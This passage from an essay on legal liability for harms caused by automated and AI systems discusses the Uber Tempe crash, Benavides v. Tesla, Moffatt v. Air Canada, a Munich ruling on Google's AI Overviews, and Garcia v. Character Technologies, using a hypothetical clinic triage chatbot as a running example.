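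The pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the system made such mistakes likely. People who mostly watch a machine pay less attention and their own skills fade, yet they have to take over when flying is hardest. Engineers call this the handoff problem. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take control, so whatever goes wrong after that looks like pilot error. For decades, American regulations have also made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much more of the flying.

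Operators do not always get the blame. The manufacturer was mainly blamed for the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. The technicians could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident.

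She was writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. We can't learn from a few well-chosen accidents how often the blame is misplaced. An operator is a crumple zone only if they had little control, which we have to find out in each case.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened.

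Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company policy. About six seconds before the crash, she looked down towards it. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so the emergency response was left to Vasquez. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

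The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and thought that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also found that Uber had made her failure both more likely and more dangerous:

- It had removed the second employee who used to ride in each test car.
- It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.
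- It had no safety division, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.
- It had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The report describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported. A critique on the website Visual Expert calls it surprising that the board accepted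 so much about Uber's failures but still named the driver as the probable cause and listed those failures only as contributing factors. The board says that it does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Elish notes that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case, announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She did not explain why in her letter, but recommended more analysis of what the driver could have seen. A grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

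We can only guess at the reasons for treating Vasquez and Uber differently, but the evidence against Vasquez was much easier to turn into a criminal charge. She had one clear duty, and phone records and video showed her neglecting it. Uber's failures were spread over many decisions, probably made by different people, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for test cars, so Uber could not be accused of evading one. Uber also settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, so no jury compared the company's fault with the driver's in their case.

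Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Nobody can watch an uneventful road perfectly for hours, but she could have left the show off. It was reasonable to hold her responsible, but much less reasonable that only she faced charges, given how much Uber had done to make a lapse like hers fatal.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami compared a driver's responsibility for a crash with the manufacturer's. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

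Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the same defense had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. In McGee's case the victims were bystanders. Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, that it should have done more to keep drivers attentive, and that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

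In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated July 9, 2026, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would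 reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

The best case for Tesla is in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. The plaintiffs wanted location limits on Autopilot, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and the braking feature might have made cars stop suddenly for hazards that weren't there. The groups warn that makers will stop offering safety features if they have to pay when reckless people misuse them.

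This is a serious objection to the finding that the car was defective, but a weaker argument that McGee's fault should excuse Tesla. If the car should have done more to keep drivers attentive, the missing feature was meant for inattentive drivers like him.

### What the 67/33 split shows

The jury treated fault as something a user and a manufacturer can share, even when most of it is the user's. Its percentages compare how badly each side behaved, not how much of the crash each physically caused. On the plaintiffs' theory, the crash required both a distracted driver and a car that let him stay distracted, and there is no formula for dividing an outcome that needs both. Another jury might have split the fault 80/20 or 50/50.

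The division of fault still determines how much each party pays. Tesla owes its third of the compensation but not McGee's two-thirds share of about $86 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, so what they receive for his share depends on that settlement. When each party pays only its own share, assigning a large percentage to an individual driver can leave victims with much less than their loss.

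How much Tesla owes also depends on who was hurt. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that under the rules in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. The company would then have owed tens of millions of dollars less for the same defect and the same split of fault, not counting any punitive damages.

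Punitive damages differ because they punish a defendant for its own conduct. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Only the second claim matters here, because a company can deserve punishment for misleading its customers even if a particular customer behaved worse.

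One verdict, still under appeal, can't establish how juries will treat these cases, and many never reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled another suit before trial, over a fatal crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

### How people blame drivers and machines

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and the researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried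 that juries would therefore go too easy on faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might work better.

In four experiments with about a thousand participants, Liu and Du (2022), *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had caused an equivalent one. People seem to be more lenient towards the machine mainly when there is also a careless human to blame, which is the situation that a supervision duty creates.

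A third study bears more directly on Elish's objection. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked people about crashes of partly automated cars. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. So explaining the handoff problem to a jury may not change its verdict.

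Participants in these experiments judged short written stories, whereas jurors hear days of evidence. The Miami jury gave the driver most of the blame, as the experiments suggested it would, but it was not lenient towards Tesla.

### When a warning or a duty to supervise is enough

People who are warned of a danger also need some way to avoid it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that companies often add a human review step that works mainly as a legal shield. It says that for real oversight, reviewers need to know what the system proposes to do and why, have enough time to consider it, and have the power to stop it. The lawyers met all these conditions. The Air France pilots had the power to act, but the warnings misled them and they had very little time.

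Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal, so she appears to pass the test. But her job also required a level of attention that people can't reliably sustain, and a fair test has to take that into account. An employer who knows that supervisors' attention drifts has to plan for it, with shorter shifts, a second person or an alarm. If the employer does this and the supervisor still watches television, most of the blame can fairly move to the supervisor.

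Warnings do less to shift responsibility to users when the supplier also encourages people to ignore them. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, telling drivers in 2015 that the car was almost ready for them to take their hands off the wheel, but that they had to keep them on. A driver who hears this knows the rule but may reasonably doubt that it matters much.

A warning also can't bind people who never received it. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the car or agreed to supervise it. Tesla's warnings might justify moving some of the cost from Tesla to McGee, but they are no reason for the victims to bear it.

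### The nurse and the patient

In the clinic example, if each of the forty patients sent one message a minute, the nurse would have a second and a half to read each message, with no flag to show which chat needed attention. Blaming the nurse would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. At most, the nurse should have told the managers that forty chats were too many, and a nurse who had done that would bear little blame.

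If the nurse had been handling four chats with a working flag and had missed the alert while watching a show, the nurse would deserve real blame, as Vasquez did. Even then, making the nurse pay alone would be a mistake. If a court assigned the nurse 67% of the fault and each party paid only its own share, the patient would have to collect $670,000 from someone on a nurse's salary, unless the clinic had to pay as the employer.

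The patient chose to use the chatbot and left out a symptom, but the patient's share of the fault depends on what the chatbot asked. If it asked directly about numbness on one side of the body and the patient denied having any, a jury might fairly assign the patient, say, 10% of the fault and reduce the award from $1,000,000 to $900,000. If it never asked, the patient did nothing wrong, because people consult a triage service when they don't know which symptoms are important. A notice saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would not change this, because the patient had no way to tell that this answer was one of them.

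## The view that the organisation deploying the AI should answer

On a third view, the organisation that deploys an AI system should answer for the harm that follows. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient advice that the patient could not have known was wrong, the clinic would be responsible because it chose to have a chatbot advise its patients. The deployer could have chosen another system or none, and it makes or saves money by using this one. An injured person usually knows who the deployer is, but may never find out who trained the model or labelled the data. And if the deployer had employed a person to do the same work, it would be liable for that person's carelessness.

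### The comparison with an employee

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders rely mainly on a comparison with employees. They think the law should treat an AI agent as acting on behalf of whoever deploys it, as a legal agent does. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and it has to honour a contract that its representative signs. If it could avoid these obligations by using software, it would have a reason to replace its writers, lawyers or doctors with something cheaper that also freed it from liability.

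This argument about incentives works even if an AI system is nothing like a person, because it only requires that a company should not gain a legal advantage by replacing a person with a machine. But it doesn't justify treating the company worse than if it had used a person. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness, not for every mistake, so we would need a way to decide whether a chatbot's mistake was careless.

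Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether the system did at least as well as a human would have done. They admit that judges usually assess a person's conduct by imagining themselves in that person's place, and that judges can't do this with a machine, but expert witnesses could still say what a competent professional would have done. Under this test, the clinic would pay if a competent triage nurse who read the same messages would not have told the patient to wait, even if the clinic had chosen and supervised the chatbot carefully.

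### How English law reaches the deployer

English law often reaches the same result without comparing the AI to an employee. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English law applies to new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chaired it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce published the final text on 7 July 2026, after consulting on a draft in January. The text doesn't bind any court, though judges are likely to consider it.

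An employer is vicariously liable only if somebody else has done wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce concluded an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. Schneier's rule is therefore a proposal for what the law should be, at least in England. A deployer can still be liable in several other ways.

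An organisation that deploys an AI system can be liable for its own carelessness. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the failures for which the taskforce thinks a court might find a professional negligent, including using an unsuitable model, not investigating it before use, and not testing it or checking its output. If the system acts autonomously, the deployer is liable for the resulting harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The deployer is also vicariously liable for employees who use the system carelessly, because vicarious liability applies to the acts of people.

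A business may also be responsible for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a company's website this way. To decide whether the company was negligent, the court should look at how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, not just at what it told the customer.

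The most demanding rule concerns "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation keeps even when it gives the work to someone else. A hospital owes its patients such a duty. The taskforce thinks a hospital is likely to be liable when an AI system causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the system's use. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that a National Health Service trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

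Most businesses owe no such duty to the people they might injure, so the law still has the weakness that worries Schneier. Suppose an employee of a haulage company carelessly routes a lorry over a weak private bridge, and the bridge collapses. The company must compensate the bridge's owner. If software had picked the same route, and the company had chosen, tested and supervised that software with proper care, the owner might get nothing from the company. Parliament could remove this difference by making businesses vicariously liable for software that does an employee's job.

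### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case against a deployer, also one of the smallest, is Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada. His grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page on the same site, which stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

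In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference between the two fares, bringing the total to C$812.02 with interest and fees. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small development in law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

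Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Bristows' *AI chatbot flies solo and Air Canada foots the bill* reports that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The phrase about a separate entity was the tribunal's description of what the argument implied, though Schneier presents it as the airline's own argument. The airline also said that Moffatt could have followed the link to the correct page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of Air Canada's website was accurate and another was not.

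*Moffatt* is weak evidence about how courts will treat modern AI. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was. According to Best Lawyers, an Air Canada spokesperson later said the chatbot predated generative AI. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, because it holds a company responsible for what its website tells customers, whether an employee or a program wrote it.

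### Google's search summaries

A German court has applied similar reasoning to a system that certainly uses generative AI. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ordered Google on 28 May to stop making false claims about a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When people typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, then answered "yes" and described subscription traps, bills for services based on phone calls that never took place, and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

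Google argued that it was only showing information from other people's websites, as a search engine does, and so had to act only when someone told it of an obvious violation. It added that users could follow the links and check, and that they generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected these arguments for several reasons:

- The overview made new claims in its own words, including some that appeared on none of the linked pages.
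- Google could compare the overview with those pages, whereas it cannot investigate everything on the web.
- People need search results to use the internet, but they don't need an AI summary of them.
- The chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. A summary that people had to check link by link would also lose much of its value.
- The publishers could not sue the websites, because those had never made the claims. If Google had no duty to act on false claims that were not obvious, the victims would have no adequate protection.

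The ruling is an interim injunction, narrower than some headlines suggested. It carries fines of up to €250,000 for each breach and awards no damages. Under German law, the publishers did not have to prove fault to get this kind of order, but they might have to for compensation. The court refused two of their requests, one because the claim in question had never appeared in the overview and the other because they had not shown the claim to be false. It also left open whether Google had any duty to check before the publishers complained to it in February. Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the ruling alongside a second German decision as part of a debate that is still open.

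An English court might give more weight to Google's label. The UK taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A company that invites the public to rely on the text would find this harder to argue.

Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it survives. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them, and applies that rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That estimate is too high because not every search produces an overview, and most mistakes don't defame anyone. But he is right that the number of mistakes matters, because Google can't have people read each summary. It would have to improve the system or stop it from answering some questions, such as whether a named company is a fraud.

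*LG München I* is less helpful when different organisations develop and deploy the AI, because Google did both. The court held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. In the clinic example, the first reason applies to the clinic and the second mostly to the developer.

### When the supplier makes the decision

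In two other cases, courts considered the responsibility of the company that supplied the software rather than that of the deployer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used hiring software from the American company Workday. He said they all rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, and he sued Workday rather than the employers.

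American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court for Northern California, let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that if employers had given Workday the job of rejecting or advancing applicants, as he alleged, it made no difference that Workday used software to do it. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged forty and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither order found Workday liable.

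The "agent" in *Mobley v. Workday* is the software company, whereas in Schneier's argument it is the software. A company is a legal person and can be liable, so the American court avoided the difficulty that the UK taskforce found with vicarious liability. Workday's liability would not excuse the employers, since someone who delegates a task to an agent normally remains responsible for it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and a general explanation, but treated the details of its method as a trade secret. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect people, and gives those people a right to meaningful information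 about how the computer decided. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was such a decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling concerns explanations and data rights, not compensation, and it left a German court to decide whether German law allowed an exception.

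Both cases depend on how the deployer used the software. An employer that read every application, or a bank that treated the score as one minor factor, would have made the decision itself. When the deployer mostly accepts what the software produces, it makes sense for the supplier to answer as well.

### Risks that the deployer cannot see or fix

The bank did not know SCHUFA's method, and deployers often know just as little about the AI they buy. This is Reed and colleagues' main objection to rules aimed only at deployers. A bank or hospital has to assess the risks of its AI system without knowing what the developer assumed, which dangers it found or how the safeguards work. It could ask for this information in the contract, but confidentiality limits what suppliers will share, and a buyer may not know what to ask for. The deployer can therefore be liable for a risk it could not understand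 or control.

Regulators have usually refused to accept the machine's autonomy as an excuse when they impose fines and orders, which are separate from victims' claims. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not properly understood the model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for relying on its results.

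Reed and colleagues also think the regulated firm should remain primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the AI acts, but they want regulators to involve the suppliers as well. British financial firms, for example, must make sure that the companies they outsource work to cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data. The large technology suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers, which a small clinic asking on its own would probably not get.

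Any rule that depends on what the deployer knew can reward ignorance. A firm that monitors its system closely creates records that can prove it knew of a danger, while one that barely monitors can say it didn't know. The law can avoid this by treating a failure to monitor as careless in itself, as the UK taskforce does, or by making the deployer liable whatever it knew.

The usual reply to the objection points to three choices, each of which helps deployers less than it seems to. They can refuse to buy a system, test it before using it, or claim against the supplier afterwards.

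An organisation can refuse an AI system most easily when using it is optional. But the taskforce warns that professionals could be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. Clyde & Co give the example of a radiologist who ignores a tool that is good at finding tumours. As such tools become normal, a hospital may face claims whether or not it buys one.

Testing reveals common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a clinic tries a chatbot on 100 descriptions of strokes. If the chatbot misjudges one stroke in twenty, the clinic has more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it misjudges one in a thousand, the clinic has about a 90% chance of seeing none. A developer can run many thousands of tests, so the clinic depends on the developer to share its results on rare faults.

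A deployer needs a legal basis to claim against its supplier. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care?* advises hospitals to use licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share of liability. Without such a contract, an English hospital can claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only from someone who is also liable to the patient. This condition may exclude the developer of a general-purpose model. Enyo Law report that such a developer is less likely to be liable in negligence for unforeseeable uses of the model, and strict product liability in England currently applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product.

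So it may be unfair for the deployer to bear the whole loss. But that is a reason to give the deployer stronger claims against its suppliers, not to deny the victim compensation, because the victim knew even less about the system and had no say in choosing it.

### What the clinic could have known

Reed and colleagues' objection applies to some of the faults in the clinic example much better than to others.

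| Fault | Could the clinic have found it? | Could the clinic have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data supplier mislabelled dialogues | Almost certainly not | No |
| The developer knew that the model understated urgent symptoms | Perhaps, by asking for test results or running its own tests | No, but it could have refused to use the chatbot |
| The integrator removed the flag | Yes, by asking how doubtful cases reached the nurse | Yes, by insisting on the flag or choosing another product |
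| One nurse watched forty chats | It chose the number | Yes |

The clinic can fairly complain about the mislabelled dialogues, and about the developer's results if the developer refused to share them. It can't fairly complain about the flag, because a clinic that relies on a nurse to catch mistakes should find out how the nurse will learn of them.

If the clinic has to answer for the chatbot, the patient can claim the whole $1,000,000 from the clinic without working out who did what further up the chain. A court that treated the clinic like an English hospital would probably reach this result through the clinic's non-delegable duty. The patient could also sue over the staffing alone, though the clinic would again reply that no flagged case reached the nurse. English law sometimes relaxes the ordinary test of causation when several careless parties contribute to a single harm and no one contribution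 was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant then only has to show that the defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this relaxed test could not apply to AI. The clinic example seems to fit, since neither the missing flag nor the short staffing was necessary or sufficient for the harm.

The case is harder to decide if everyone was careful. If the AI is treated like an employee, the clinic pays only if a competent nurse would have recognised the stroke. The answer is less certain under English law. In *Woodland v. Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the UK Supreme Court described a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. If nobody in the chain was careless, the clinic could argue that it had met this duty.

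In the original version, the clinic would then try to recover what it could from the integrator and the developer. If it failed, it would bear the cost of their faults as well as its own. If it was too small to pay $1,000,000, the patient would bear part of the loss, even though a far richer company had known about the fault before the clinic used the chatbot.

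## The view that the model developer should answer

Some lawyers would hold the model developer responsible first. A developer usually tests its model more than anyone else does, so it is likely to find a weakness first. It can also fix the weakness for everyone at once. If a hundred clinics use a model that runs on the developer's servers, one correction reaches them all. Otherwise, each clinic would have to find the problem and work around it. The best-known developers can also afford to compensate someone for a serious injury, which many of their customers can't.

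Developers have used their contracts to avoid paying. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) compared the terms of service of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their models "as is" and excluded liability for most kinds of damage, sometimes even damage they could foresee. Four also limited what they would pay to $200 or less, or to whatever the customer had paid. Such terms don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them, but they can make it hard for a clinic that has compensated a patient to recover the money from the developer.

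### Liability without a defect

Fernandez wrote the paper for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Fernandez was responding to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence, but liability would still have depended on someone being at fault. Fernandez wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, including some that nobody trained them to do.

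The main reason to hold developers strictly liable is that victims would struggle to prove fault. They don't know how the developer trained or tested the system, and even experts often can't explain why it produced a particular output. Judges would have to decide how careful a developer should have been without an agreed standard. Under a fault rule, a careful developer also pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to release a risky system less widely. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) likewise conclude in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* that better access to evidence isn't enough when models behave unpredictably, and that the risks could justify strict liability.

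These arguments matter most when everyone was careful, or when nobody can tell whether they were. In the clinic example, the developer's own test results would prove its fault if the patient's lawyers could get them. Fernandez would also hold firms further down the chain liable together with the developer, with each firm's share depending partly on what it knew about the danger.

The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that training and deploying the most advanced AI systems should count as "abnormally dangerous." American courts impose strict liability for the few activities in this category, such as blasting with explosives, because they remain dangerous even when people do them carefully.

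Weil is especially concerned about disasters so large that no company could pay for them. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so ordinary compensation gives it too little reason to prevent these disasters. He would therefore let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that reveals a risk of a much larger one. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, or $1 million on average. If the same weakness has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would also average $1 million, so the developer would bear the full expected cost of the larger risk.

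Weil's proposal is hard to apply because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance is one in ten million, the right award is $10 million. The proposal would also need a change in the law, because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that these damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

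### When a product is defective

Product liability in the United States is narrower than the liability Fernandez and Weil propose, because the claimant has to show that the product was defective. States use two main tests for whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the product's risks with its benefits, and in many states the claimant must describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. California lets claimants use either test.

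The consumer expectations test is poorly suited to a language model's ordinary mistakes, because most people know that chatbots are sometimes wrong but not how often. It works better for extreme failures, because parents, for example, do not expect an app for twelve-year-olds to have sexual conversations with their children.

A claimant can propose an alternative design even though a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, none of which is the faulty part. The proposal can change the model itself, through different training, or add something around it, such as an age check or a program that ends certain conversations. *Raine v. OpenAI* is a case about a teenager's suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family claims that OpenAI already had suitable technology and used it to block requests for copyrighted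 material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the alternative was impractical.

An alternative design can also create new risks. A more cautious medical chatbot would miss fewer strokes but send more healthy people to hospital, so a court would have to compare the two versions across all patients, not only the one who was injured.

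A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a danger. The claimant generally has to show that the maker knew or should have known of the danger, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the harm. Makers don't have to warn about obvious dangers. A notice that a language model "can make mistakes" covers only the obvious danger. A clinic that also knew the model tends to understate urgent symptoms could choose another product.

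### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important American ruling on these questions so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The case ended before anyone had proved the facts, so the account below describes the plaintiff's allegations.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who developed a language model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused on safety and fairness grounds. They left and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of these conversations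 were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he told one of the characters that he could "come home" to it. It encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that the exception was a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

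Character Technologies argued that product liability didn't apply because its app was a service. Courts usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so they have rejected claims that a video game inspired a killing. But another Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when someone claimed that its design distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's complaints were about its design, including the lack of an age check and the programming that made characters stutter and say "uhm" like people, but not to the extent that they were about the ideas it expressed.

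Hilbert says this decision treated an entire chatbot as a product, but Conway's holding was narrower. He is right, though, that the distinction is hard to apply when the chatbot's words cause the harm. If a developer trains a model to sound affectionate, the affection is part of the design, but people encounter it only as words. Plaintiffs have used a similar distinction successfully at trial against social media companies. Hilbert describes *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a judge allowed claims about features such as beauty filters, and a jury then awarded damages against Meta and Google.

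### Whether the output is protected speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but held that it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. At that stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that they are. She drew on a suggestion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the Supreme Court that when a company leaves a decision to an AI system, perhaps no human has chosen to express anything.

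FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory on its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI, an American think tank, describes a "mountain" of precedent on the company's side, including cases where speech allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide.

This objection is stronger than Conway's brief treatment suggests. People can have a right to read something even if nobody intended its exact words. But that right does not protect every part of a chatbot. An age check doesn't depend on what the characters say, and a doctor who carelessly tells a patient to wait can't escape liability by calling the advice speech.

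A chatbot that gives medical advice is somewhere between a doctor and a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its guide to wild mushrooms. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools. A triage chatbot seems closer to a chart, since patients consult it to find out what to do next, not for its ideas.

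### Why Google stayed in the case

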